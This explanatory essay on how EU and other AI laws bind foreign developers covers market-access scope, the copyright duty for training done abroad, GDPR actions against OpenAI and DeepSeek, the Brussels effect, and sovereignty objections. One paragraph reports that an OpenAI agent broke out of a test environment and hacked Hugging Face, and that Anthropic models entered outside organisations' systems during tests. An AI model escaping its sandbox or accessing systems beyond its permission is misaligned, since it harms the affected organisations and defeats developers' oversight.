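# Should national and state AI laws reach foreign developers whose models are used locally?

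## How does an AI law bind a developer in another country?

Most of the leading AI models come from a few companies in the United States and China, and people use them almost everywhere. A government that wants to regulate these models therefore has to deal with developers whose offices, staff and computers are mostly elsewhere. Several legislatures have responded with extraterritorial laws, which apply to people or conduct outside the government's own territory. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, which covers any company that supplies an AI model in the EU, wherever the company is. California and New York have narrower laws on the most powerful models, and these also cover developers outside the state.

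International lawyers distinguish the power to make a rule for someone (prescriptive jurisdiction) from the power to make them obey it (enforcement jurisdiction). States can make rules for people abroad much more easily than they can enforce them. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice left states wide freedom to make rules about events abroad, but held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. The EU can therefore impose a duty on a company in Hangzhou, but it cannot send inspectors there without China's permission.

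A state usually claims authority over conduct because it happened within its territory. Under the effects principle, it can also regulate conduct abroad that causes harm at home. American courts developed this idea in antitrust law from the *Alcoa* judgment of 1945 onwards, and the EU's Court of Justice accepted a version of it in *Intel* (2017), for effects that are foreseeable, immediate and substantial. A state can also set conditions on access to its market, requiring the products a foreign firm sells there to meet local rules, as toys and cars have had to for decades. The EU's AI Act rests mostly on this ground, which is close to the territorial one because the sale takes place inside the territory. Such a condition is harder to defend when it concerns something the firm did earlier and elsewhere, such as how it trained a model.

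### Who the AI Act covers

Article 2(1)(a) of the EU AI Act applies the law to providers who place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". Under the Act, a provider is whoever develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under their own name. A general-purpose AI model, such as one behind a chatbot, can do many kinds of task and go into many products. Placing it on the market means first making it available in the EU, paid or free.

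Paragraph 1(c) goes further and covers foreign providers and deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their work) "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", even if they have sold nothing in Europe. According to recital 22, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, the aim is to prevent circumvention. A European employer could otherwise avoid the Act by sending job applications to a contractor abroad, who would rank them with a system never offered in the EU and send back the list. The recital, however, refers to output "intended" for use in the Union, and the article omits that word. If a customer forwards results to a Paris office without telling the foreign company that produced them, the article's wording would cover the company but the recital's would not. Recitals are not binding, but a court could well use this one to read the article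 narrowly.

The output rule has limited effect for now. It applies to AI systems, meaning finished products, and not to the general-purpose models inside them. It mainly affects high-risk uses, and the EU recently postponed the main requirements for those in the AI Omnibus package. The powers over general-purpose models depend on paragraph 1(a), and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the package left them unchanged.

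The EU justifies paragraph 1(a) partly as protection and partly as fairness between competitors. A faulty model harms a person in Lisbon who relies on it just as much when its developer is in California. And if only European developers carried the duties, they would compete in their own market against rivals that had avoided the cost of compliance, and any of them could escape the duties by moving its headquarters abroad. The fairness argument is a good reason for conditions on the product itself, but it does less to explain why the EU should care how a company behaved before it had any European customers.

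Article 54 also requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before it places a general-purpose AI model on the market. The representative checks the provider's technical documentation, keeps a copy for the authorities and answers their questions. If the provider breaks its obligations, the representative must resign and inform the regulator. For ordinary AI systems the Act also puts duties on importers and distributors, but Freshfields, another law firm, points out that these roles do not exist for general-purpose models. The representative may therefore be the only person in Europe whom the regulator can contact. However, the Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on providers rather than their representatives.

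### When a model is on the EU market

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads these terms. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the guidelines are not legally binding and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

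The European Commission (2025) gives broad examples of how a model reaches the EU market. It does so when its developer first offers it there through an API (which lets other companies' software send requests to the model), builds it into a chatbot or phone app, or uploads it to a public repository for download. Using a model in an internal process can also count if that process is essential to a service for third parties or affects the rights of people in the EU.

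Suppose a developer in Texas has no European customers but licenses its model to a company in Singapore, which builds an app on it and sells the app in Spain. In the Commission's view, the model is on the EU market once the app is sold there, and the Texan developer is its provider. The developer can avoid this only by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", and the exclusion must cover other companies' products that contain the model. If the Singaporean company sells the app in Spain despite such an exclusion, it becomes the model's provider and takes on a provider's duties.

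A developer is responsible unless it excludes the EU. If it does, responsibility moves to the company launching in Europe, which did not train the model and may be unable to describe the training data. A careful company in that position would probably change models or skip the European launch.

### Copyright and training done abroad

The copyright rules are the hardest to justify on the basis of market access. Article 53(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. That law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining, which includes at least much of AI training, unless the rights holder has opted out. The policy must provide for respecting those opt-outs, and recital 106 extends the duty to training anywhere in the world. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) describes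 the aim as keeping any provider from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under looser rules elsewhere.

He thinks the recital overreaches. Copyright is territorial, so the law of the place where copying happens governs it. He takes an example from the legal scholar Alexander Peukert, in which a company does all its data mining in Japan, where the exceptions are wider, and then offers the finished model in the EU. A European author who had opted out sues. Even if a European court agreed to hear the case, it would apply Japanese law to the training, and the company would probably win.

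Defenders of the recital call it a "market entry requirement". They argue that the EU is regulating the sale of a model, and that how the model was trained is a property of the product being sold. Some add that copying during training is a functional part of making the model available in Europe. Quintais answers that training a model and offering it are legally separate acts. He also argues that a recital cannot create a duty that is not in the article. The article refers only to EU copyright law, which does not apply outside the EU.

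The Lisbon Council, the think tank that published the brief, received support for the project from Meta and Google, though Quintais states that he worked independently. The point about recitals is hard to refute, but the Act imposes an administrative fine for lacking an adequate policy and does not change whether the copying in Japan is lawful. If the legislature had put the worldwide scope in the article itself, the requirement would look much like other conditions of sale. It is for the Court of Justice to decide whether the present wording is enough.

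### A closed model from the US and open weights from China

A US company that keeps its model on its own servers and sells access places the model on the EU market when it gains its first European customer. The EU AI Act then requires the company to have technical documentation, information for the businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of its training data and an EU representative. If the company used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in training, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the company must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The company could easily carry out an order to restrict the model, because every request passes through its servers and it can turn off European accounts.

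If a Chinese company posts an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the upload counts as placing the model on the market under the guidelines. The company is the provider, not the website that hosts the file. Its duties are lighter because the Act exempts free and open-source models from both kinds of documentation and from the duty to appoint a representative. The company still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, and the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

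The R1 model from DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, shows where the line falls. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

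That is a third of the threshold, and R1's own further training was small by comparison. DeepSeek probably needs no representative in Europe for a model like this. Since R1 came out before August 2025, DeepSeek also has until August 2027 to meet the duties that do apply.

European companies that adapt such a model rarely become responsible for it either. The Commission treats a modifier as the new provider only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training compute, here some 10^24 operations. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The model may then have no importer, representative or European provider, although a company that builds a product on it still has any duties that apply to that product.

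The exemption is also narrower than the term "open weights" suggests. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licence does above 700 million a month. Developers also lose the exemption if they charge for the model, and the Commission counts hosting a model only on the developer's own site and showing advertisements to its users as a form of payment.

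Open-source developers objected to parts of this approach while the Act was being negotiated. In a joint 2023 paper, Hugging Face (the main website for sharing models), GitHub, EleutherAI and others argued that putting a component in a public repository should not by itself bring a developer under the law, and that duties designed for large firms do not suit loose collaborations. The legislature partly addressed their concerns with the open-source exemption. The Commission has taken the opposite view on uploads, at least for general-purpose models, so a volunteer group abroad with no European business can still be required to have a copyright policy.

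### What the fines amount to

Article 101 caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap only when turnover exceeds 500 million euros. For a company with a turnover of 200 million euros, the cap is 15 million, or 7.5% of turnover. At a turnover of 1 billion euros, the cap is 30 million.

Because fines are based on worldwide turnover, a company with few European sales can face a fine larger than everything it earns there. A Commission fine can be enforced inside the EU against bank accounts, subsidiaries or money that European customers owe, but courts elsewhere generally refuse to collect another government's penalties. A company with no assets in the EU therefore mainly risks losing future access to the market.

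### OpenAI and DeepSeek in Italy and Germany

European regulators tried to discipline foreign AI companies before the AI Act empowered them to do so. They used the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which also covers companies abroad that offer services to people in the EU.

At the end of March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It objected, among other things, that the company had no legal basis for using personal data in training and did not check users' ages. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time, only a representative. It still cut off ChatGPT in Italy within a day or so, and restored it four weeks later with a fuller privacy notice, a way to object to the use of data in training, and an age check. In December 2024 the Garante added a fine of 15 million euros. OpenAI called the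 fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period, and announced an appeal. OpenAI had few assets that Italy could seize, and complied with the 2023 order because it wanted to keep operating in the Italian market.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what it did with Italian users' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered it to stop processing the data, and the app disappeared from the Italian app stores. In Germany, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to stop sending users' data unlawfully to China or to withdraw its app. When DeepSeek did neither, she reported the app to Apple and Google in June as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, and the two companies then had to decide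 whether to remove it.

Because DeepSeek had no assets within reach, Berlin turned to intermediaries that have a lot to lose in Europe. This works for an app but does much less about the weights, which people had been downloading since January and could run on their own machines without sending data to China. The AI Act's power to withdraw or recall a model has the same weakness. The Commission could order a developer to take down an upload, and might persuade hosts to help, but it cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. It would have to pursue the businesses that use them one at a time.

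### The AI Office since August 2026

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. Until 2 August 2026 it could only ask them to cooperate. It sought access to Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic, for months before Anthropic agreed in June to share it, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Anthropic has European offices and customers, so a regulator had plenty to act against, but the Commission could not cite a legal duty to provide access.

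Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the office's new powers under the EU AI Act as escalating steps. The office can demand documents under Article 91. If those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, with access through an API or to the source code. Under Article 93, it can require a company to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Refusing information or blocking an evaluation is itself grounds for a fine.

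The EU has a small staff for this work. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit has 36 people. Christoph cites the group Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the office by the end of July. A panel of 60 independent experts also supports the office.

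The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm acts as EU representative for model providers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked these developers about protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring of use after release. It put copyright questions to more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal enquiries. A company that does not answer gets a second request and then risks a fine.

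A series of accidents posed a harder test. In July an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this threat is new in connection with specific incidents. The AI Office has since sent both companies requests about the incidents. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing a Euronews report, that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found these insufficient.

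Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the accidents, since it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model is on the market. In its guidelines, the Commission treats a model as the same model from the start of its main training run, and counts later development as part of the same life cycle, during which the provider must manage risks continuously. That reading is fairly persuasive for a new test of a model that Europeans can already use, but much weaker for a model that has never been released, because the EU would then be supervising an experiment in another country on the basis of a sale that may never happen. Much therefore depends on which versions were available in the EU, and Cornelißen reports that the Commission declined to say. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies.

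## Do foreign developers change their products worldwide to meet EU rules?

The AI Act binds foreign developers because of what they supply in Europe, but they may follow its rules everywhere because that is cheaper than running two versions of a product. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book. The effect is de facto when companies voluntarily apply EU rules worldwide, and de jure when other governments copy the rules into their own law. The de facto effect can lead to the de jure one, because a company that already follows a European rule at home loses little if its own government adopts it, and may lobby for it so that rivals bear the same cost.

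The usual example is privacy law, since websites worldwide now ask for consent to cookies. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* also lists competition policy, environmental standards, health and safety, and online hate speech among the fields where Bradford found the effect.

### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford expects an EU law to spread only when five conditions are met. The EU needs a large market, the capacity to write and enforce rules, and rules strict enough that a company meeting them also satisfies the rules of most other countries. The target must be inelastic, meaning that it cannot escape the rules by moving elsewhere. The product must also be non-divisible, meaning that making a separate European version is impossible or too expensive.

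The EU has about 450 million consumers, so the first condition holds for most large AI companies. The EU's regulatory capacity is more doubtful. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, thought it was easy to show because the EU had consulted experts for years and had decades of experience with product safety law. But they wrote before the AI Office had started work, and the office's small staff makes their view look optimistic.

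The Act sets strict rules for the most powerful general-purpose models but requires little beyond disclosure for low-risk systems. Almada and Radu point out that some countries have proposed tougher rules for particular applications, such as recommender systems that choose what people see online. A company that met only the EU's rules for these applications would have to do more to meet the tougher ones.

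The inelasticity condition mostly holds too. An investor can move capital to a country with looser rules, but a chatbot company cannot move its European users. It can still avoid EU rules by no longer serving those users.

I think most of the disagreement is about non-divisibility, because developers can vary some parts of a model by market but not others. Developers train a large model once, at great expense, and are unlikely to train a second one for Europe. Safety tests and protection of the weights also apply to the whole model, so a risk assessment done to meet EU rules benefits American users too. But a chatbot runs on the company's own servers, so the company can usually turn on a label, filter or feature for Europeans only. Rules about how developers build and test models should therefore be more likely to change products worldwide than rules about what users see.

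### One version, two versions or none

The company's choice depends on how the costs compare. Suppose it would earn a profit of E in the EU before compliance costs and would spend C to meet the rules. Selling the compliant version everywhere would also lose it L outside the EU, through lower quality or slower releases. Keeping a separate EU version would instead cost D in engineering and upkeep. If leaving the EU counts as zero, a single worldwide version is worth E − C − L and a separate EU version is worth E − C − D.

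All the numbers below are invented, in millions of euros a year.

| Case | E | C | L | D | One worldwide version | Separate EU version | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that users barely notice | 100 | 20 | 5 | 15 | **75** | 65 | 0 |
| A rule that makes the product worse | 100 | 20 | 40 | 15 | 40 | **65** | 0 |
| The same rule, with few European sales | 30 | 20 | 40 | 15 | −30 | −5 | **0** |

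Only the first case produces a de facto Brussels effect. The compliance cost C doesn't affect whether the company makes one version or two, since it pays C either way, but a high C can lead it to withdraw from Europe. L can also fall over time. If California or South Korea adopts a similar rule, the company gives up less by applying the EU rule everywhere. A withdrawal may last only a few months or cover a single feature.

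### What researchers predicted

The most detailed early forecast was Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They tentatively concluded that both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the Act. They expected the de facto form mainly in "high-risk" systems from large US companies, including medical devices and some software for managing workers. Their main reason was the cost of "early forking". If compliance changes something basic in a product's design, the developer has to split the product early to offer a separate EU version, and then maintain two sets of technology. They expected less effect where markets are already regional, as in credit scoring.

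They analysed the European Commission's 2021 draft, which had no specific rules for general-purpose models. But they foresaw that the legislature might add some, and that developers of such models might design them to meet EU requirements so that customers' products would comply by default.

Alex Engler was more sceptical in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also written before the law was final. He agreed that factories would probably standardise, because a second production line is expensive, but software is more flexible. LinkedIn's job recommendations draw on one worldwide network, so a change for Europe would probably affect everyone, whereas a firm that builds a separate hiring model for each client could follow the Act only in the models it builds for European clients. Engler expected websites worldwide to add notices telling people they are talking to a chatbot,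 because this is easy to do, but he considered it a minor change.

Almada and Radu also expected a limited effect, and they worried about a "Brussels side-effect", in which the Act's weaknesses could spread abroad. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act largely on its power over the internal market and wrote it as a product safety law. Such laws treat risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. That works for a faulty brake, but less well for discrimination or for many small intrusions that add up. If engineers everywhere work to the European standard, they may neglect harms that the standard leaves out, and governments that copy the law may copy its gaps.

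A country loses by copying the EU's law if it would otherwise have passed a stronger one, but it probably gains if it would have passed nothing. Almada and Radu themselves consider the side-effect less likely among governments than among companies, because most governments can add the protections that the EU had to leave out.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The forecasts about high-risk systems cannot be tested until those rules apply, in December 2027 at the earliest. The rules for general-purpose models already apply, and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 gives some evidence of how foreign developers have responded.

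The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the US, Cohere from Canada and Mistral from France. Meta is not on the list, and neither are DeepSeek, Alibaba and the other large Chinese developers. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright duties.

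Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act (Kroet, 2025). xAI said it supported AI safety but called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach (The Star, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). Google signed the code but warned of unintended consequences (The Decoder, *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Anthropic was more positive, describing the code as a flexible standard that would leave room for innovation.

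Meta must still comply with the Act even though it refused to sign the code. Signing does not show that a company changed much, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their own frameworks for testing dangerous capabilities in 2023, and the code's safety chapter requires similar work. When a company follows the chapter, the effects reach users outside Europe because the requirements apply to the model itself. But it is hard to tell how much of that work the companies would have done anyway.

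### Claude's watermark

Anthropic's text watermark is a clearer case. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method. A language model writes one word (or part of one) at a time, and when several words would do equally well, a random number settles the choice. With the watermark, a secret key and the last few words determine that number instead. Readers see no difference, but anyone with the key can check whether a long enough passage fits the pattern.

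The watermark applies worldwide. Anthropic says it is doing this "at launch" because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the mark by region, and says it will keep looking at other approaches. In early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* still said the company would mark output from supported models wherever Claude is available.

Raschka, who writes about machine learning, asked why the company did not restrict the watermark to Europeans, since it works while the model is running and needs no retraining. The company probably could do this technically, but text moves between countries easily, and a report generated in Texas may go to a client in Paris. Restricting the watermark by user location would miss that report, while applying it to everyone avoids the problem and, according to the company, does not make the writing worse. This case is close to the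 first row of the table.

The law firm Barnes & Thornburg links the change to new transparency rules in both California and Europe. But California's AI Transparency Act requires hidden marks only in images, video and audio, not text. That law may help explain Anthropic's labels on image files, but EU rules are the more likely cause of the text watermark, and the only cause the company gives.

About 190 organisations have signed the separate 2026 code on marking AI-generated content. De Biase (2026) reported in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* that Meta, which refused the earlier code, accepted this one. Accepting it does not oblige Meta to mark content outside Europe.

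### Companies that cite the Act

Supporters of the Brussels effect often quote a 2026 Thomson Reuters Foundation finding that 47% of the companies citing the AI Act are headquartered outside the EU. The foundation's AI Company Data Initiative, run with UNESCO, gathers public disclosures and survey answers from companies in 11 sectors, according to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*. The analysis covers 2,973 companies and more than 100,000 data points.

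Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, gives the percentages behind the headline. Only 13% of the companies have a formal framework for governing AI, 53% of those mention the Act, and 47% of those are from outside the EU:

2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96

So the headline rests on about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. American companies make up 35% of them, which is about 34.

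These companies mentioned the Act in a governance document, but the researchers did not compare products before and after the Act or check whether customers in Ohio get the same safeguards as customers in Lyon. Many of the 96 also sell in Europe, and following the Act there, as they must, is not a Brussels effect. The 47% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many companies in the sample were from outside the EU. If 70% of the 2,973 were, for example, those companies would be less likely to cite the Act than European ones. The foundation itself concludes, fairly cautiously, that the effect "is not yet broad-based" and is strongest where companies have a commercial reason to align.

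*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), a study of chatbot companies' privacy policies, found less influence. It reports that the policies still use the vocabulary of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and that only Mistral refers explicitly to the AI Act. But one would expect privacy policies to focus on privacy law, and the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models were only a few months old at the time.

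### Products that reached Europe late or not at all

Companies have withheld AI products from Europe several times. Most of the cases with a known cause involve laws other than the AI Act, though commentators often blame it.

Privacy law accounts for several of the delayed or withheld AI releases in the EU. Google postponed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot in 2023 after questions from Ireland's data protection authority. Meta put off the EU launch of its AI assistant in 2024, when the same authority objected to its plan to train on Europeans' posts, and released it there in March 2025. Meta also withheld the Llama models that can process images, through licence terms that excluded people and companies based in the EU. It complained of unpredictable regulation, and its main dispute with regulators at the time was over training data.

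Apple has delayed AI features in the EU and blames competition law. In 2024 it held back Apple Intelligence because of the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open up to rivals. The features reached European iPhones the following spring. In June 2026 Apple announced another delay in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026). It said regulators wanted it to give any rival assistant direct access to users' data and control over other apps, and had rejected its plan to introduce a safer system over 18 months. *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026) reported the response of Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, who said the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" and that the company had simply asked for an exemption.

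The two sides disagree about who is at fault, but the AI Act is an unlikely cause. Apple planned to offer the same assistant to Europeans on Macs, where the AI Act applies as it does on phones. The difference is that the Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems, but not the Mac's, under the Digital Markets Act.

GovAI researchers examined 375 large language models and found that 11% reached the EU late or never, compared with 7% in the UK, according to Figueiredo (2026). They attributed most of the regulatory delays to the GDPR and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. The UK figure supports their conclusion, since Britain kept its version of the GDPR after leaving the EU but has no AI Act. But the Commission could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, so the study covers a period when developers risked little by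 breaking them.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no publicly released model that a company delayed or withheld from the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026. It adds that US national security restrictions may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than European regulation, since export controls led Anthropic to pull its Fable and Mythos models.

### South Korea, Brazil and Canada

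Other governments have also borrowed from the EU, though its influence is easier to see in the categories and duties in their laws than in the provisions that apply to foreign developers.

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. It applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, and requires large foreign companies without a Korean office to appoint a local agent. Its "high-impact" category resembles the EU's high-risk one, and it places safety duties on models above a set amount of training compute. But its rules on foreign companies have precedents in Korean law. Korea's competition law has covered foreign conduct with domestic effects since 2004, in very similar words, and online companies have had to appoint local agents since 2019. The agent requirement may be partly based on the GDPR's requirement to appoint a representative. Fines under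 the new law are capped at 30 million won, roughly 20,000 dollars, and the government promised at least a year without them, so the law puts far less pressure on foreign developers than the EU's does.

Brazil's Bill 2338 passed the Senate in December 2024 and went to the Chamber of Deputies. It follows the EU in banning some uses of AI and regulating high-risk ones. The Senate's text sets rules for AI in Brazil and has no detailed clause on foreign providers like the one in the AI Act, but it would probably still apply to a foreign company that supplies a system there. The maximum fine is 50 million reais per violation, and the percentage cap is based on turnover in Brazil, not worldwide. The bill also gives people affected by AI the right to an explanation and the right to contest decisions. Brazil's senators took the EU's structure and added protections for individuals, which is some evidence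 against the side-effect.

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of Bill C-27, lapsed in January 2025 when the government ended the parliamentary session. It would have covered companies that design, develop or supply AI systems in the course of international or interprovincial trade, including foreign developers selling to Canadians. That wording reflects Canada's constitution, which gives the federal parliament power over such trade. The EU's influence came later, in 2023, when the government proposed amendments, including duties for general-purpose systems, partly to bring the bill closer to the EU's AI Act.

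### Europe's own second thoughts

While other governments were studying the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy were trying to weaken it. In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, they jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, then called foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, and wanted the law to regulate uses of AI instead of the underlying technology.

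Mistral, a Paris company then only a few months old, also argued that rules on models would favour large American companies, which could more easily afford to comply. One of its advisers and shareholders, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until 2022. The final compromise on the AI Act kept binding duties, but reserved the heaviest for models with systemic risk and gave open-source developers exemptions. Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, and some members of the European Parliament complained that its talk of European independence had misled them. It signed the Code of Practice in 2025, but its chief executive also joined other European business leaders that July in asking for a two-year pause in the Act.

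Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, gave the critics more support. In his September 2024 report on European competitiveness, he argued that the EU's approach to technology companies was holding back innovation, and counted about 100 technology laws and more than 270 regulators. A year later he called for a pause in the rules on high-risk systems.

The EU granted most of that request in the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin. According to *MARLA* (2026), the duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months.

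*EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish think tank Funcas, called the delay understandable but warned that announcing strict rules and then postponing them would damage the EU's credibility as a global rule-setter. The warning seems right for companies deciding how to design a product. Building a European requirement into every version makes sense if the requirement will last, but a company that expects further postponements has a reason to wait, or to make a last-minute change just for Europe.

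Developers of new general-purpose models have had to meet the EU's duties on those models since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists these duties as already applicable, alongside the deferred dates for the high-risk rules.

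## Do these laws intrude on other countries' right to govern themselves?

Governments and companies that object to the AI Act's reach often say it violates sovereignty, but the word covers several complaints. The democratic complaint is that the law binds people who had no vote on it. Another concerns comity, the restraint one government shows out of respect for another's laws, and arises when a company receives conflicting orders. A third is that a rule made for one market may slow development everywhere. A law can be open to one of these objections and not the others.

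### Rules made without a vote

In *When Pigs Fly*, a speech she gave as a US Federal Trade Commissioner, Holyoak (2024) borrowed a hypothetical example from a brief led by the state of Iowa. In it, Iowa bans the sale of lobsters caught in cages too small for the lobsters to turn around in. The Atlantic fishermen affected by the ban cannot vote in Iowa, so its legislators have no need to listen to them. Holyoak found it "troubling that states are legislating for those to whom they are not accountable". She was talking about American states, but a developer in California could make the same objection to EU law.

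The main reply is that sellers have always had to obey the rules of the markets they sell in. Iowans decide what shops in Iowa may sell, and a fisherman from outside Iowa who dislikes their rules can sell elsewhere. If outsiders were exempt because they have no vote, Iowans would lose control of their own market, which is also a loss of self-government.

Holyoak points out that leaving a market is not always realistic. Fishermen could easily stop selling to Iowa's 3.2 million people, but California is too large for most producers to abandon, and few big AI companies could ignore the EU. This fairly describes the pressure on companies, but a principle based on that pressure would let only small countries regulate their markets.

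Foreign developers also have more influence in Brussels than the fishermen have in Iowa. Euronews (2025) quoted an EU official who called US companies "very proactive" in the drafting of the Code of Practice. Users outside Europe have a stronger democratic complaint, because they may get a product redesigned for the EU without having a vote or a lobbyist there. Not all of them would object. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* cites opinion polls suggesting that Americans support the AI Act and would like similar legislation at home. Some South African civil society groups, however, worry about copying European digital rules uncritically.

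### When the rule is about training

The argument that a country is only setting conditions for access to its own market works best when a company can make a different version for each country, as carmakers do with headlamps. But developers are unlikely to train a separate model for Europe, so they have to either follow EU training rules everywhere or stay out of the European market.

Governments have set conditions like this before. In 1989 the US Congress banned shrimp imports from countries whose fishing fleets did not protect sea turtles the way American fleets had to. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a country may sometimes make market access depend on how foreigners produce something, and noted that the turtles also swam in American waters. It still ruled against the US for applying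 the ban unfairly, partly because the US had negotiated seriously with some countries and not others. The Appellate Body accepted a revised version of the ban in 2001.

That case was about goods, and trade law may well treat online access to a model as a service, which falls under different rules. But the case suggests a sensible test, which is whether the way a product was made affects something the importing country has a real stake in.

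The AI Act's duty to assess systemic risk during training is easy to defend, because a model that can help someone attack a hospital's computers endangers Europeans wherever the developer trained it. So is the requirement to publish a summary of training data, since the developer can write one without changing the model.

The copyright policy is harder to justify. The EU has a stake in what happens to European authors, but copying their works in Japan, where it may be lawful, does not make the model more dangerous to its users. A developer that removes those works from its training data to satisfy the EU also removes them for Japanese users. The argument that developers consent to EU rules by entering the EU market is good for the safety duties but fairly weak for the copyright policy.

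### Conflicting orders

*Why Trump's Tech Defense in the EU Is an 'America First' Policy* (Thayer, 2026) described comity as central to the American complaint against the EU's Digital Markets Act, on competition, and Digital Services Act, on online content. The argument could extend to the EU's AI Act, but two laws can differ without conflicting. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), the US Supreme Court allowed an American antitrust case against London reinsurers because British law permitted their conduct but did not require it, so they could obey both countries' laws.

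By that standard, the AI Act causes few conflicts with American law. No federal law forbids developers to test for dangerous capabilities or publish a summary of their training data, so they can follow the stricter rule.

The AI Office's demands for documents and access to models are more likely to cause a real conflict. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without Beijing's permission. If the office demanded training records from Alibaba and Beijing refused, Alibaba would have to break one law or the other. US export controls could put an American developer in the same position if they barred foreigners from accessing a model the office wanted to evaluate.

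The AI Act has no general clause on what the Commission should do in such a case. The Commission could accept a test by the other country's AI institute, or inspect the material on the developer's premises. Both options need the other government's cooperation, so comity is partly a reason to negotiate before a dispute starts.

### One market's rules and everyone's costs

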